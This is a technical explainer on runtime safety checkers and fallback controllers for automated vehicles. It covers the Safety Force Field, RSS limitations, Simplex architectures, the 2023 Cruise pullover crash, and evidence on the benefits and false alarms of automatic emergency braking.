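NVIDIA's Safety Force Field is also based on the places that road users might need, but it assumes that they brake. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* gives each road user two braking schedules. One, the "safety procedure", is the least braking required of them in a conflict, and the other is the hardest braking they can manage. The road user's "claimed set" is everything between the two in space and time.

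Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its safety procedure is to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and its maximum braking is 8. Two seconds after it starts braking, it will be 24 to 32 metres further on, and it will stop 25 to 50 metres from where it started braking. The positions it could occupy at each moment form its claimed set. If the claimed sets of two cars don't overlap, and both drivers brake within their limits, the cars can't collide. The checker must make the automated car start its safety procedure before the sets overlap.

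Unlike RSS, the method doesn't separate lengthways from sideways movement. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage in car parks and on roads without lane markings, where it isn't clear which direction is sideways. The method also includes margins for reaction time and for delays in other software.

NVIDIA accepts that nobody can guarantee that a car will avoid collisions whatever other road users do. A driver who is looking at a phone and doesn't brake will leave the claimed set, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The two braking schedules are also design choices, like the braking values in RSS.

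### Ice, hills and bends

One criticism is that simple formulas treat braking as a fixed property of a car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS for Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, and found several ways in which the real value changes during a drive:

- Friction depends on the tyres and on the exact strip of road under them. In snow, the car ahead may brake on a cleared track while the one behind has its wheels on ice.
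- Slopes reduce grip slightly and make gravity work against the brakes. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car can brake at about 4.9 metres per second squared on the flat but only 3.9 on a 10% descent, which is less than the 4 assumed in the example above.
- Bends use up grip. If the tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared in total and the bend takes 4, only 3 remain for braking, because the two forces act at right angles.

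The car ahead can also stop faster than expected. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, or it may hit a boulder that has just fallen onto the road.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the following gap for a range of conditions, with both cars travelling at 25 metres per second and a response time of 0.5 seconds. With good brakes on both cars, the gap is about 40 metres. If the car behind is on ice and the one in front has excellent grip, the gap is 727 metres. A checker that used one worst-case value for all weather would have to keep that distance even on a dry summer day.

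Koopman and colleagues also found and corrected a mistake in the RSS formula that matters when the car behind has better brakes than the car ahead. The formula compares the places where the two cars stop, which is enough if the car behind has the weaker brakes. But if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car ahead at only 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a required gap of zero. The car behind gains 0.75 metres during its response time and another 1.1 metres while braking to the other car's speed, so it would hit the car ahead unless the gap was at least 1.9 metres.

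They divide changing conditions into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "possible ice on a hill". Within each region the braking values have firm limits, and engineers can prove that the gap based on those limits is safe. The car switches between regions as the evidence changes. It might switch to an icy region when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, or to one that requires a very low speed when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow.

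This keeps the gap short in good conditions, and the proof still holds within each region. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region, which is a judgement about probabilities. If the car mistakes black ice for a wet road, it will use a correct proof whose assumptions don't match the actual conditions.

### When other people break the rules

A guarantee that holds only when other road users obey the law would be of little use if they broke it all the time. Designers can build common offences into the assumptions, as the Munich group does by allowing for speeds of up to 120% of the limit, or drop an assumption once somebody has broken it. RSS also requires the car to take evasive action when another driver doesn't respond properly, if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

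These answers work best when the car can detect an offence early, as with a driver who is already speeding, because the checker then has time to adjust. It may not have time when a driver suddenly runs a red light, because until that moment it was allowed to assume that the driver would stop.

The evasive action is also less reliable than the rest of RSS. It relies on a simple prediction that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking as before. The rule requires the car to use a suitable manoeuvre if one exists, but nobody can guarantee that one will.

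### Blame and harm

Under RSS, a car can hurt someone without being to blame. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing. A car with a green light may drive on at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, RSS doesn't hold the car responsible.

Two cars are travelling on a road where traffic has priority, one at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and the other at 8 (29 km/h). Both can brake at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of each car, the slower one stops after about 7 metres, but the faster one hits the child at more than 10 metres per second. Under the assumption that pedestrians there won't step out, both cars have behaved correctly, and a checker based on that assumption would have accepted either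 speed.

A crash can occur without either vehicle in it being responsible. Suppose a driver notices a stationary car at the last moment and swerves round it, and the automated car behind hits the stationary car because it has no time to stop. The automated car was allowed to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance, and the stationary car was not at fault. Only the driver who swerved, who wasn't in the collision, broke the rules.

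Defenders of RSS can reply that its limits are a minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend them for extreme cases and expect the driving function to rarely need them. A good driving function would slow down near children even if the checker didn't require it. But the driving function is unverified, so the proof doesn't cover this extra caution.

RSS also defines blame in a technical sense, based on one interpretation of the duty of care, and a court may reach a different conclusion about the same crash. Because the proof is about blame in this sense, estimating how many people a car will injure also requires crash data.

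### Are the gaps too cautious?

A longer gap also has drawbacks. If another driver moves into the middle of a 58-metre gap, the automated car is left about 27 metres behind that vehicle and has to drop back. On a busy motorway this could happen repeatedly.

People generally drive closer than RSS allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that gaps of much less than 1.5 seconds are common on motorways, whereas the 58-metre gap in the example is 2.3 seconds. By the same formula, a human driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have to leave 99 metres. Drivers usually avoid collisions at shorter gaps because the car ahead seldom brakes as hard as it can, and when it does, they can often brake harder than 4 metres per second squared.

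Assumptions about hidden road users have a similar effect. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early methods that modelled an endlessly long vehicle emerging at top speed from every blind spot. These methods could bring a car to a standstill in dense traffic, or make its behaviour so unpredictable that it endangered others.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends adjustable values because the right balance between safety and usefulness depends on local driving habits. This makes sense for keeping traffic moving, but the same proof then provides different protection in different cities. Where drivers follow closely, adopting their habits would make the car more usable but also more likely to crash when somebody brakes hard.

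Another option is to estimate how likely each movement is, as many learned predictors do, and ignore the least likely ones. The car can then drive more naturally. However, Koschi and Althoff point out that a proof requires strict limits on what others may do, and probability distributions usually don't set them. The designer then has to show by testing that the ignored movements are rare enough.

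The table compares the methods. All of the guarantees also assume that the car has detected the other road users correctly.

| Method | What it assumes about others | What it guarantees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The car ahead brakes no harder than a chosen value; others give way when they should; hidden road users keep to chosen speeds | The car doesn't cause a collision | Agreed values; protection from crashes that others cause; a way to know the grip of the road |
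| IEEE 2846-2022 | Names the quantities to limit in each scenario | Nothing about the safety of the system | The values themselves; perception and prediction errors |
| Set-based prediction | Others may do anything within chosen physical limits and traffic rules | The car doesn't cause a collision while others stay inside the predicted areas | Complete maps; road tests in traffic in which the car follows the trajectories planned from the latest predictions |
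| Safety Force Field | Others brake at least as hard as their safety procedure and no harder than their maximum | No collision between road users whose claimed sets stay separate | Protection from drivers who don't brake; certainty about each road user's braking |

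## Is there always a safe fallback to switch to?

All of these guarantees also require the car to have a safe action available when the checker rejects a proposal. In most of the examples so far, the car brakes, and Perception Simplex always brings it to a full stop. In classical Simplex, engineers verify one fallback controller in advance and work out the states from which it can recover. That is difficult for anything as complicated as a car in traffic, so newer designs search for a safe fallback during the drive and let the network act only once they have found one.

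### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, treat the fallback controller as an unverified black box, just like the network. Either of them may be wrong. The checker always holds a stored sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe, and every cycle has four steps:

1. The learned driving function proposes one command.
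2. The fallback controller plans a sequence that starts with this command and then brings the car to safety, such as "hold speed for one cycle, then brake until stationary".
3. The checker predicts where the whole sequence would take the car. If every state on the way is safe, and the car could go on repeating the last command for ever, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If not, or if the checker runs out of time, it keeps the old sequence.
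4. The car carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the checker keeps the rest.

The car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, or 42 if it holds its speed for a tenth of a second before braking. The checker accepts this hold-then-brake sequence when the gap is 45 metres and again at 43, but rejects it at 41. By then the car has already carried out the "hold speed" part of the sequence accepted at 43 metres, so it carries out the rest and brakes until stationary. It stops with a metre to spare, as it did with the classical switch, but without anyone having to calculate the recoverable set beforehand.

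Suppose a bug makes the fallback controller plan to brake at only half strength when the gap is 43 metres. The new sequence fails the check, so the car carries out the stored one and stops early, 3 metres short of the lorry, instead of crashing.

The proof is by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the checker only replaces it with another safe one. The proof assumes a correct checker and an accurate model of how the car moves. It would also hold for a checker that rejected everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the network keeps control. The network keeps control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. Real components won't fully meet these conditions, and a poor fallback planner will make the car brake unnecessarily.

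The team tested the design on simulated F-16s steered by neural networks. Two aircraft collided without the checker, but when it was running, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but they can keep flying in circles that don't intersect. For a car, the command to repeat forever will usually be to stand still.

### Fail-safe trajectories

The checker that Pek, Manzinger and colleagues built on the Munich group's traffic predictions works similarly, but it checks whole trajectories and accounts for other road users. For each intended trajectory, the software also plans a fail-safe trajectory that branches off it. It then checks that the car would stay clear of every place another road user could legally reach. If it can't verify a new pair in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024)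 applies the idea to software made up of many driving behaviours, each of which has to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan.

A fail-safe trajectory has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, but the car does not have to stop. On a motorway, *SanDRA* allows the trajectory to end by handing control to an adaptive cruise controller that engineers have proved correct. The car then follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance instead of stopping in its lane.

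Designers also have to decide how gentle the manoeuvre should be. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in 5 seconds if it brakes at 4. The software must predict other road users' movements until the car stops. If the prediction ignores traffic rules, another vehicle that can accelerate at 8 metres per second squared in any direction could be 25 metres from its expected position after 2.5 seconds and 100 metres from it after 5. Comfortable fail-safe trajectories therefore leave less free road to plan in, so the car drives more cautiously. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

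### Handing control back to the network

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the network as soon as the checker accepts a new sequence. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) suggests two more cautious rules, because a network that has just made a mistake may well repeat it. The first simulates the network driving for a set number of steps and returns control only if the checker would not intervene. The second waits until the system is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Neither rule affects the safety guarantee, since the checker still examines every command afterwards.

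Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback controller drives. The network keeps proposing commands in "shadow mode", and the system simulates each one for one step without carrying it out. Any command that the checker would reject earns a large penalty, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to avoid such commands.

Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on an inverted pendulum, applying it during training, before the network was put to use. They compared it with a more obvious method, which replaces each bad command with the fallback controller's command and trains the network on that. After a million training steps, they ran each network from the same 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacement commands produced an unrecoverable command in every run, while the penalised networks never did. The replacement method probably left the bad commands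 out of training, so the networks never learned to avoid them. The result is clear for a pendulum, where the controller receives the full state. It is weaker evidence about a driving network that has failed to detect a lorry, because the simulation used for retraining would leave the lorry out too.

Switching too often between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller would be stable alone. Suppose that after either controller takes over, the car's distance from its path grows by 20% in the first half-second and then shrinks, reaching half its starting value after 2 seconds. If the system switches every half-second, the distance grows about sixfold in 5 seconds. If each controller drives for at least 2 seconds, the distance falls to half or less between switches.

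Designers can therefore set a minimum time between switches. Alternatively, they can prove that some measure of the error, such as a Lyapunov function, falls at every switch, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Designers can also make the threshold for returning control stricter than the one for taking it away. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the fallback controller took over when V exceeded 0.25. The designer could make it keep control until V had fallen to 0.2.

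### Places where stopping is dangerous

An automated car that can't continue should reach a stopped state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not necessarily a minimal risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car can't be minimising risk if it stops without analysing its surroundings.

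Stopping is not always a safe fallback, because a car stopped in a live motorway lane can be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 36 metres per second (130 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 162 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 27 metres per second unless there is room to swerve. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the left-hand lane of a motorway and a tunnel as examples of places where simply stopping is risky.

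The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but someone still has to get the car away from it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, found that regulations describe how a car should reach its stopping place but give little guidance on how it should leave. The standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement before the car resumes its journey. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is, sending it back into fast traffic and driving it slowly to the next exit. The connection could drop during the move, or a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that sometimes no option is acceptable. They suggest that perhaps a car shouldn't drive where it couldn't reach an acceptable stop. This resembles ASTM's rule that an aircraft may fly only in conditions its recovery functions cover.

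At a railway crossing, the right fallback changes within seconds. Suppose a car 5 metres long is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop, and the danger zone around the tracks is 8 metres wide. If the car starts braking at least 10 metres before the zone, it stops before entering. If its front is already 3 metres inside, it stops with its rear just clear on the far side. Those two points are 13 metres apart, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds, and braking anywhere between them would leave part of the car in the danger zone. The only safe fallback there is to keep going. The checker must therefore confirm, before the car passes its last stopping point, that there is at least one car length of free space beyond the zone. The fallback controller must also be able to drive across, not just brake.

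A stopped car can also harm people without hitting them. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, and the city's transport agency complained that robotaxis had repeatedly held up buses, light rail and streetcars. In 2026 a driverless car in Austin reportedly stopped in the way of an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. The reports don't show how often this happens, but they do show that defining the safe set only by collisions is too narrow, because that definition would count every one of these cars as safe.

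### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, then carried out a "pullover maneuver" and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She survived with severe injuries.

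Koopman pieced together a timeline from that report and the technical analysis attached to it, by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the car's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
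| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before moving. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that it moved because the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. The software classified the crash as a side impact. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them. The car stopped early only because a wheel was spinning against her body and the software detected that the car wasn't moving as it should. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

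In this case, the fallback manoeuvre needed its own checker. Checking the planned path against the car's list of road users would probably not have helped, because the woman was no longer on the list. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that Cruise may have made its choice because it had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Clearing the road quickly helps an ambulance behind the car, but is the wrong thing to do when somebody is under the car.

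### Why a driverless car needs a third channel

Pulling over, crossing the tracks and waiting for the right moment to stop all require a system that still works. A single doer/checker pair doesn't provide one, because it outputs nothing when the checker rejects a trajectory, even if the checker is faulty and the trajectory was good. The pair is therefore fail-silent, and Schmid (2021) explains that this is not enough once the driver no longer has to watch the road. Safety then also depends on availability, the ability to keep working.

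Törngren and colleagues propose a simpler supervisor channel that takes over when the main one fails and can carry out several manoeuvres, including an emergency stop and a move to the side of the road. They argue that adding a copy of the main system doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can verify the copy either, one fault may disable both, and the car needs a way to choose between the two channels when they disagree. If the supervisor fails, the main channel has to stop the car because it no longer has a backup. For a remaining channel that fails once in 10,000 hours, for example, the chance of failure is 1 in 600,000 if the car takes a minute to stop, but 1 in 10,000 if it carries on for an hour.

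TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a four-part design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. A primary system and a fallback system each plan how the car should move, a monitor checks both plans, and a decision system forwards an approved one. The primary, the fallback and the monitor are separate "fault-containment units", meaning engineers treat the whole unit as faulty if any part of it is. Each may fail in any way, but the design assumes that a failure doesn't spread from one to another.

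The design can tolerate the failure of any one of these three:

- If the primary produces a dangerous plan, the monitor rejects it and the car follows the fallback's plan.
- If the fallback fails, the car continues with the primary's plan.
- If the monitor approves everything, the primary's plan is still good. If it rejects both plans, the monitor itself must be the faulty part, since only one unit has failed, and the decision system can safely forward either plan.

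The decision system must not fail in an arbitrary way, so Kopetz splits it into two units built with established fail-safe methods. TTTech Auto used a model checker to explore every combination of failures in the design and reports that the design is safe. Like the commander/monitor proof, the model checking doesn't show that the monitor will recognise a dangerous plan.

TTTech Auto's target is at most one failure in 100 million hours. To meet that target under the formula for Mobileye's three-part scheme, each unit would have to run for about 17,000 hours between failures, if the failures are independent.

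The Autonomous, a network in which competing companies work on shared safety problems, published Kopetz's design and set up a working group on safety and architecture. *Coopetition as Enabler for Safe Self-Driving Cars* (Steiner, 2021) describes what the group might produce, including a common format for trajectories and a list of checks for collisions, instability, leaving the lane and speeding. A trajectory that passes them all counts only as "possibly safe". The group still had to decide where to draw the boundaries between fault-containment units and what information may cross them. More exchange would reduce needless disagreements between the channels but also give a fault more ways to spread.

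### Choosing a fallback and finishing the journey

A vehicle with several fallback controllers can choose the one that suits the situation. Jäger and colleagues tried this with a small wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. They analysed 24 versions of a path-following controller and kept two. The slower one could recover from more states, while the faster one recovered sooner. The checker accepts a command from the unverified controller if either fallback could recover from the resulting state. During a recovery, the checker can start with the slower controller and change to the faster one when the proof allows.

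The team first ran simulations that matched the model used for the proof. The unverified controller used the same path-following method as the fallbacks, but a deliberate fault made it steer the wrong way for three seconds. The robot never broke the limit in 1,000 runs. Having two fallbacks let it stray further before the checker intervened, with an average deviation at the switch of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone.

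On the real robot, wheel slip and delays made the calculation inaccurate. When the checker looked only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed by as much as 11 metres. When it looked half a second ahead, the robot stayed within the limit with either controller alone, but with both it exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. These violations happened when the robot switched directly to the faster controller, and looking three-quarters of a second ahead prevented them all. Having more fallbacks let the robot recover from more states, but it also added a switch that could go wrong. The proof didn't supply a sufficient safety margin, so the team had to find one by experiment.

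Even a fallback that avoids every collision may leave the car unable to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe for the moment but skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the remaining fuel. Its checker predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car could no longer drive safely or finish its mission. In 108 simulated drives with such faults, the checker raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. Checkers that tested only for driving hazards detected none of the mission faults, and a Simplex design with only those checks also succeeded 44% of the time.

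The checker needed the fallback less often when it predicted further ahead. With a one-step prediction, it activated the fallback about 17 times per drive, and 52% of missions succeeded. With four steps, it activated the fallback about 5 times per drive, and 72% succeeded, though in drives without faults it rejected 8% of commands that would have been fine.

Thirty drives still failed their mission, although the checker had activated the fallback in every one. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. In nine of the 30 drives, the checker detected the mission fault late or not at all, and in 24 the car also broke its limits for safe driving. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, where a car slowing down in its lane has few escape routes.

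## What do wrong interventions cost? Evidence from automatic emergency braking

In the earlier example, a checker on a good network was worth having only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of its wrong interventions led to a crash. Robotaxi companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate that fraction. The best substitute is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which checks a human driver, because it is the only checker with a record on millions of ordinary cars.

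### Warning, partial braking, full braking

Radar, cameras or both measure the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast it is closing. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and the driver does nothing. With settings typical of many designs, the response builds up in stages:

1. At 2.6 seconds to collision, or 52 metres, the system sounds a warning.
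2. At 1.6 seconds, or 32 metres, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, about half of what the car can do.
3. A second later, when the car is doing 16 metres per second and is 14 metres from the lorry, it brakes fully, at 8 metres per second squared.

The car hits the lorry at just under 6 metres per second. Full braking from 32 metres would have avoided the collision, because the car needs 25 metres to stop.

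The system waits because the driver may be about to steer round the lorry. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds, so at 1.6 seconds a driver who has seen the lorry still has time. Braking hard then would interfere with a safe manoeuvre. Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up only at the last moment for the same reason. Drivers can usually override AEB by steering or pressing the accelerator. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* explains that if they are already braking but too gently, the system adds to their braking.

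At low speeds, a system can wait until the driver can no longer steer away and still prevent the crash. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can stop in time if full braking starts 0.6 seconds before it would hit the lorry, when it is already too late to steer. At 20 metres per second, full braking has to start 1.25 seconds before, and a system that waited until the driver could no longer steer away would hit the lorry at about 11 metres per second. Early AEB was therefore mainly a low-speed system, and at higher speeds it often made crashes less severe instead of preventing them.

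### How many crashes it prevents

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the regulator NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

Police reports don't record how far each car had driven, so the analysts measured exposure to traffic by counting crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. They assumed that a car's own AEB has no effect on those crashes. Cars with AEB struck the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB the ratio was 0.76, so the unadjusted reduction is 58%. After adjusting for the driver, the road, the weather and the tendency of newer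 cars to crash less, PARTS put the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The estimated reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

A second study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), checked this with odometer readings. It covers 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups and finds a 50% reduction per mile. The benefit is slightly larger for serious crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports 55% fewer front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

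AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes when the obstacle is not a car. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied more than 160,000 crashes. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the systems reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41% and with medium or heavy lorries by 38%. For pedestrians and cyclists, PARTS found a reduction of 9%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%.

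AEB performance also depends on the geometry of the encounter. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models tested by the motoring organisation AAA avoided collisions in standard junction scenarios, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) finds that cars with AEB make up an unexpectedly large share of front-to-rear crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. The study doesn't measure effectiveness, but one would expect AEB to have trouble in the first two conditions, because on a bend the sensors may lose the vehicle ahead, and on ice the car needs much more room than a braking threshold set for dry roads allows.

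None of the PARTS studies could determine whether AEB was switched on at the time of a crash. Their figures therefore measure the effect of having AEB in the car, including any benefit lost because drivers turned it off.

### One false alarm in 120 million checks

Suppose a car needs automatic braking once every 100,000 miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that distance takes about 3,333 hours, or 12 million seconds. If the system checks the road 10 times a second, it makes 120 million checks for each time the car needs automatic braking. Even if it never misses a real danger, one false alarm per 120 million checks would make half of its interventions wrong.

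In general, if the system makes N checks for each real need, detects a real need with probability d and gives a false alarm with probability f on each check, the wrong share of its interventions is

fN / (fN + d)

With one false alarm in every 12 million checks, 10 out of 11 interventions are wrong, because an intervention is so rarely needed. That error rate is excellent by the usual standards for a detector.

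Police-reported crashes are rarer still. In PARTS's mileage data, cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about once every 4.5 million miles. A system that prevents half of these crashes prevents one about every 9 million miles. If it also brakes wrongly once every 100,000 miles, it does so about 90 times for each reported crash it prevents, though some of its other interventions will prevent minor collisions that nobody reports.

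Waiting for several detections in a row before braking filters out random errors but not persistent ones. If a detector reports an obstacle that isn't there in one check out of 1,000, and these errors are independent, three false reports in a row will occur only once in a billion. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. But the errors are not independent, because a steel plate in the road or an overhead sign may reflect radar in the same misleading way for as long as the car is approaching it. Designers then have to wait longer, require confirmation from a second sensor, or ignore a whole class of signals. Some radar-based systems have ignored most stationary objects at high speed for this reason, which also makes them likely to miss a stopped lorry.

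### Do cars with AEB get more rear-end damage?

If false braking caused many crashes, other drivers would run into the back of cars with AEB more often. PARTS's mileage study can test this because it doesn't use those crashes to measure exposure. It found that other vehicles hit cars with AEB from behind 6% less often than cars without it, with a confidence interval of 1% to 10%. Treating each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 14% less often to 3% more often. One possible reason for a reduction is that a warned driver brakes earlier and more gently, which gives the driver behind more time.

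At the least favourable end of the wider interval, AEB would increase crashes in which another vehicle runs into the car by 3%. Cars without AEB were hit this way about once every 2.25 million miles, so the increase would mean one extra crash every 75 million miles. AEB prevents a crash of the other kind about every 9 million miles, so it would still prevent about eight crashes for each one it adds.

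The same figure gives a rough idea of how dangerous a single false alarm is. An extra crash every 75 million miles would mean 1 for every 750 wrong interventions if cars brake wrongly once every 100,000 miles, or 1 for every 7,500 if they do so once every 10,000 miles. The researchers didn't count false alarms, so either could be closer to the truth. The result is also a net effect, so the crashes that earlier, gentler braking prevents could hide those that false braking causes. The mileage data don't include drivers' ages or the roads they used.

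The harm from a sudden stop depends partly on the car behind. Red-light cameras make some drivers stop abruptly, which leads to more rear-end crashes. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports that the spread of AEB reduces this side effect. Wrong interventions should likewise become less dangerous as more of the cars behind have AEB.

### Complaints, investigations and recalls

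A few models can brake wrongly much more often than the fleet average. Automotive Fleet reports that NHTSA investigated about 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 over complaints of "phantom braking", and that drivers also complained about the Honda Accord, Honda CR-V and Mazda3.

When NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation in February 2022, it had 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Many of these drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which controls the speed continuously, so the unwanted braking may have come from the driving function rather than a checker. In the Honda case, NHTSA began with 278 complaints of unwanted braking by the AEB system, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is about 22 per 1,000 complaints, far more than the estimate from the mileage data, but drivers are much more likely to report unwanted braking if it leads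 to a crash.

Two recalls did concern the checker itself. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3s because a programming error could make the emergency braking react to objects that weren't there. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update, because a communication fault between two chips could produce a wrong estimate of another vehicle's speed and make the car brake for no reason. Tesla withdrew the update within hours and temporarily switched off emergency braking on some cars, which left their drivers without a system that normally halves their rear-end crashes. Drivers also lose protection when they switch a system off themselves, and PARTS notes that they often do this with lane-keeping assistance.

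Zoox's 2025 recall of 258 vehicles for hard braking is harder to classify. It followed crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test cars, including the April 2024 crash described earlier. The case shows that unnecessary hard braking by an automated car can cause a crash, but not that Zoox's collision checker was responsible.

### The dispute over the US rule

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all the cars they sold in the United States. They met the last part of the commitment in 2026, but the systems only had to pass an easy test. For example, a system could pass the 25 mph version by slowing the car by 10 mph. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) adds that many current systems do much better.

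Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is far stricter. The system must work at any forward speed above 6.2 miles per hour, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. It must respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 90 miles per hour and to a pedestrian at up to 45. In the tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead from speeds of up to 50 miles per hour when the driver doesn't brake, and up to 62 when the driver brakes too weakly to stop in time. It must also avoid pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

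United Nations Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, requires less. On a dry road, a car must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h. Between about 40 and 60 km/h, it may hit the other car if it has slowed enough.

This difference affects false alarms. If a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then at 40 km/h it can wait to brake fully until 0.7 seconds before the collision, when the driver can no longer steer away. At 50 miles per hour (80 km/h), the car must brake fully 1.4 seconds before the collision, while an alert driver could still swerve. To pass the American test, a system therefore has to brake in some situations that the driver would have handled, and has to recognise the obstacle from 31 metres away instead of 8.

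The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' lobby group, argues that the rule would cause more rear-end collisions, according to Automotive Fleet. The PARTS results can't refute this, because most of the cars in those studies have systems that brake late. They show that wrong interventions by such systems do little harm, but a system that brakes hard at 1.4 seconds may do more.

The 2024 rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) in either test. These tests can catch a crude error, but a system that passes them could still brake wrongly once in 12 million checks.

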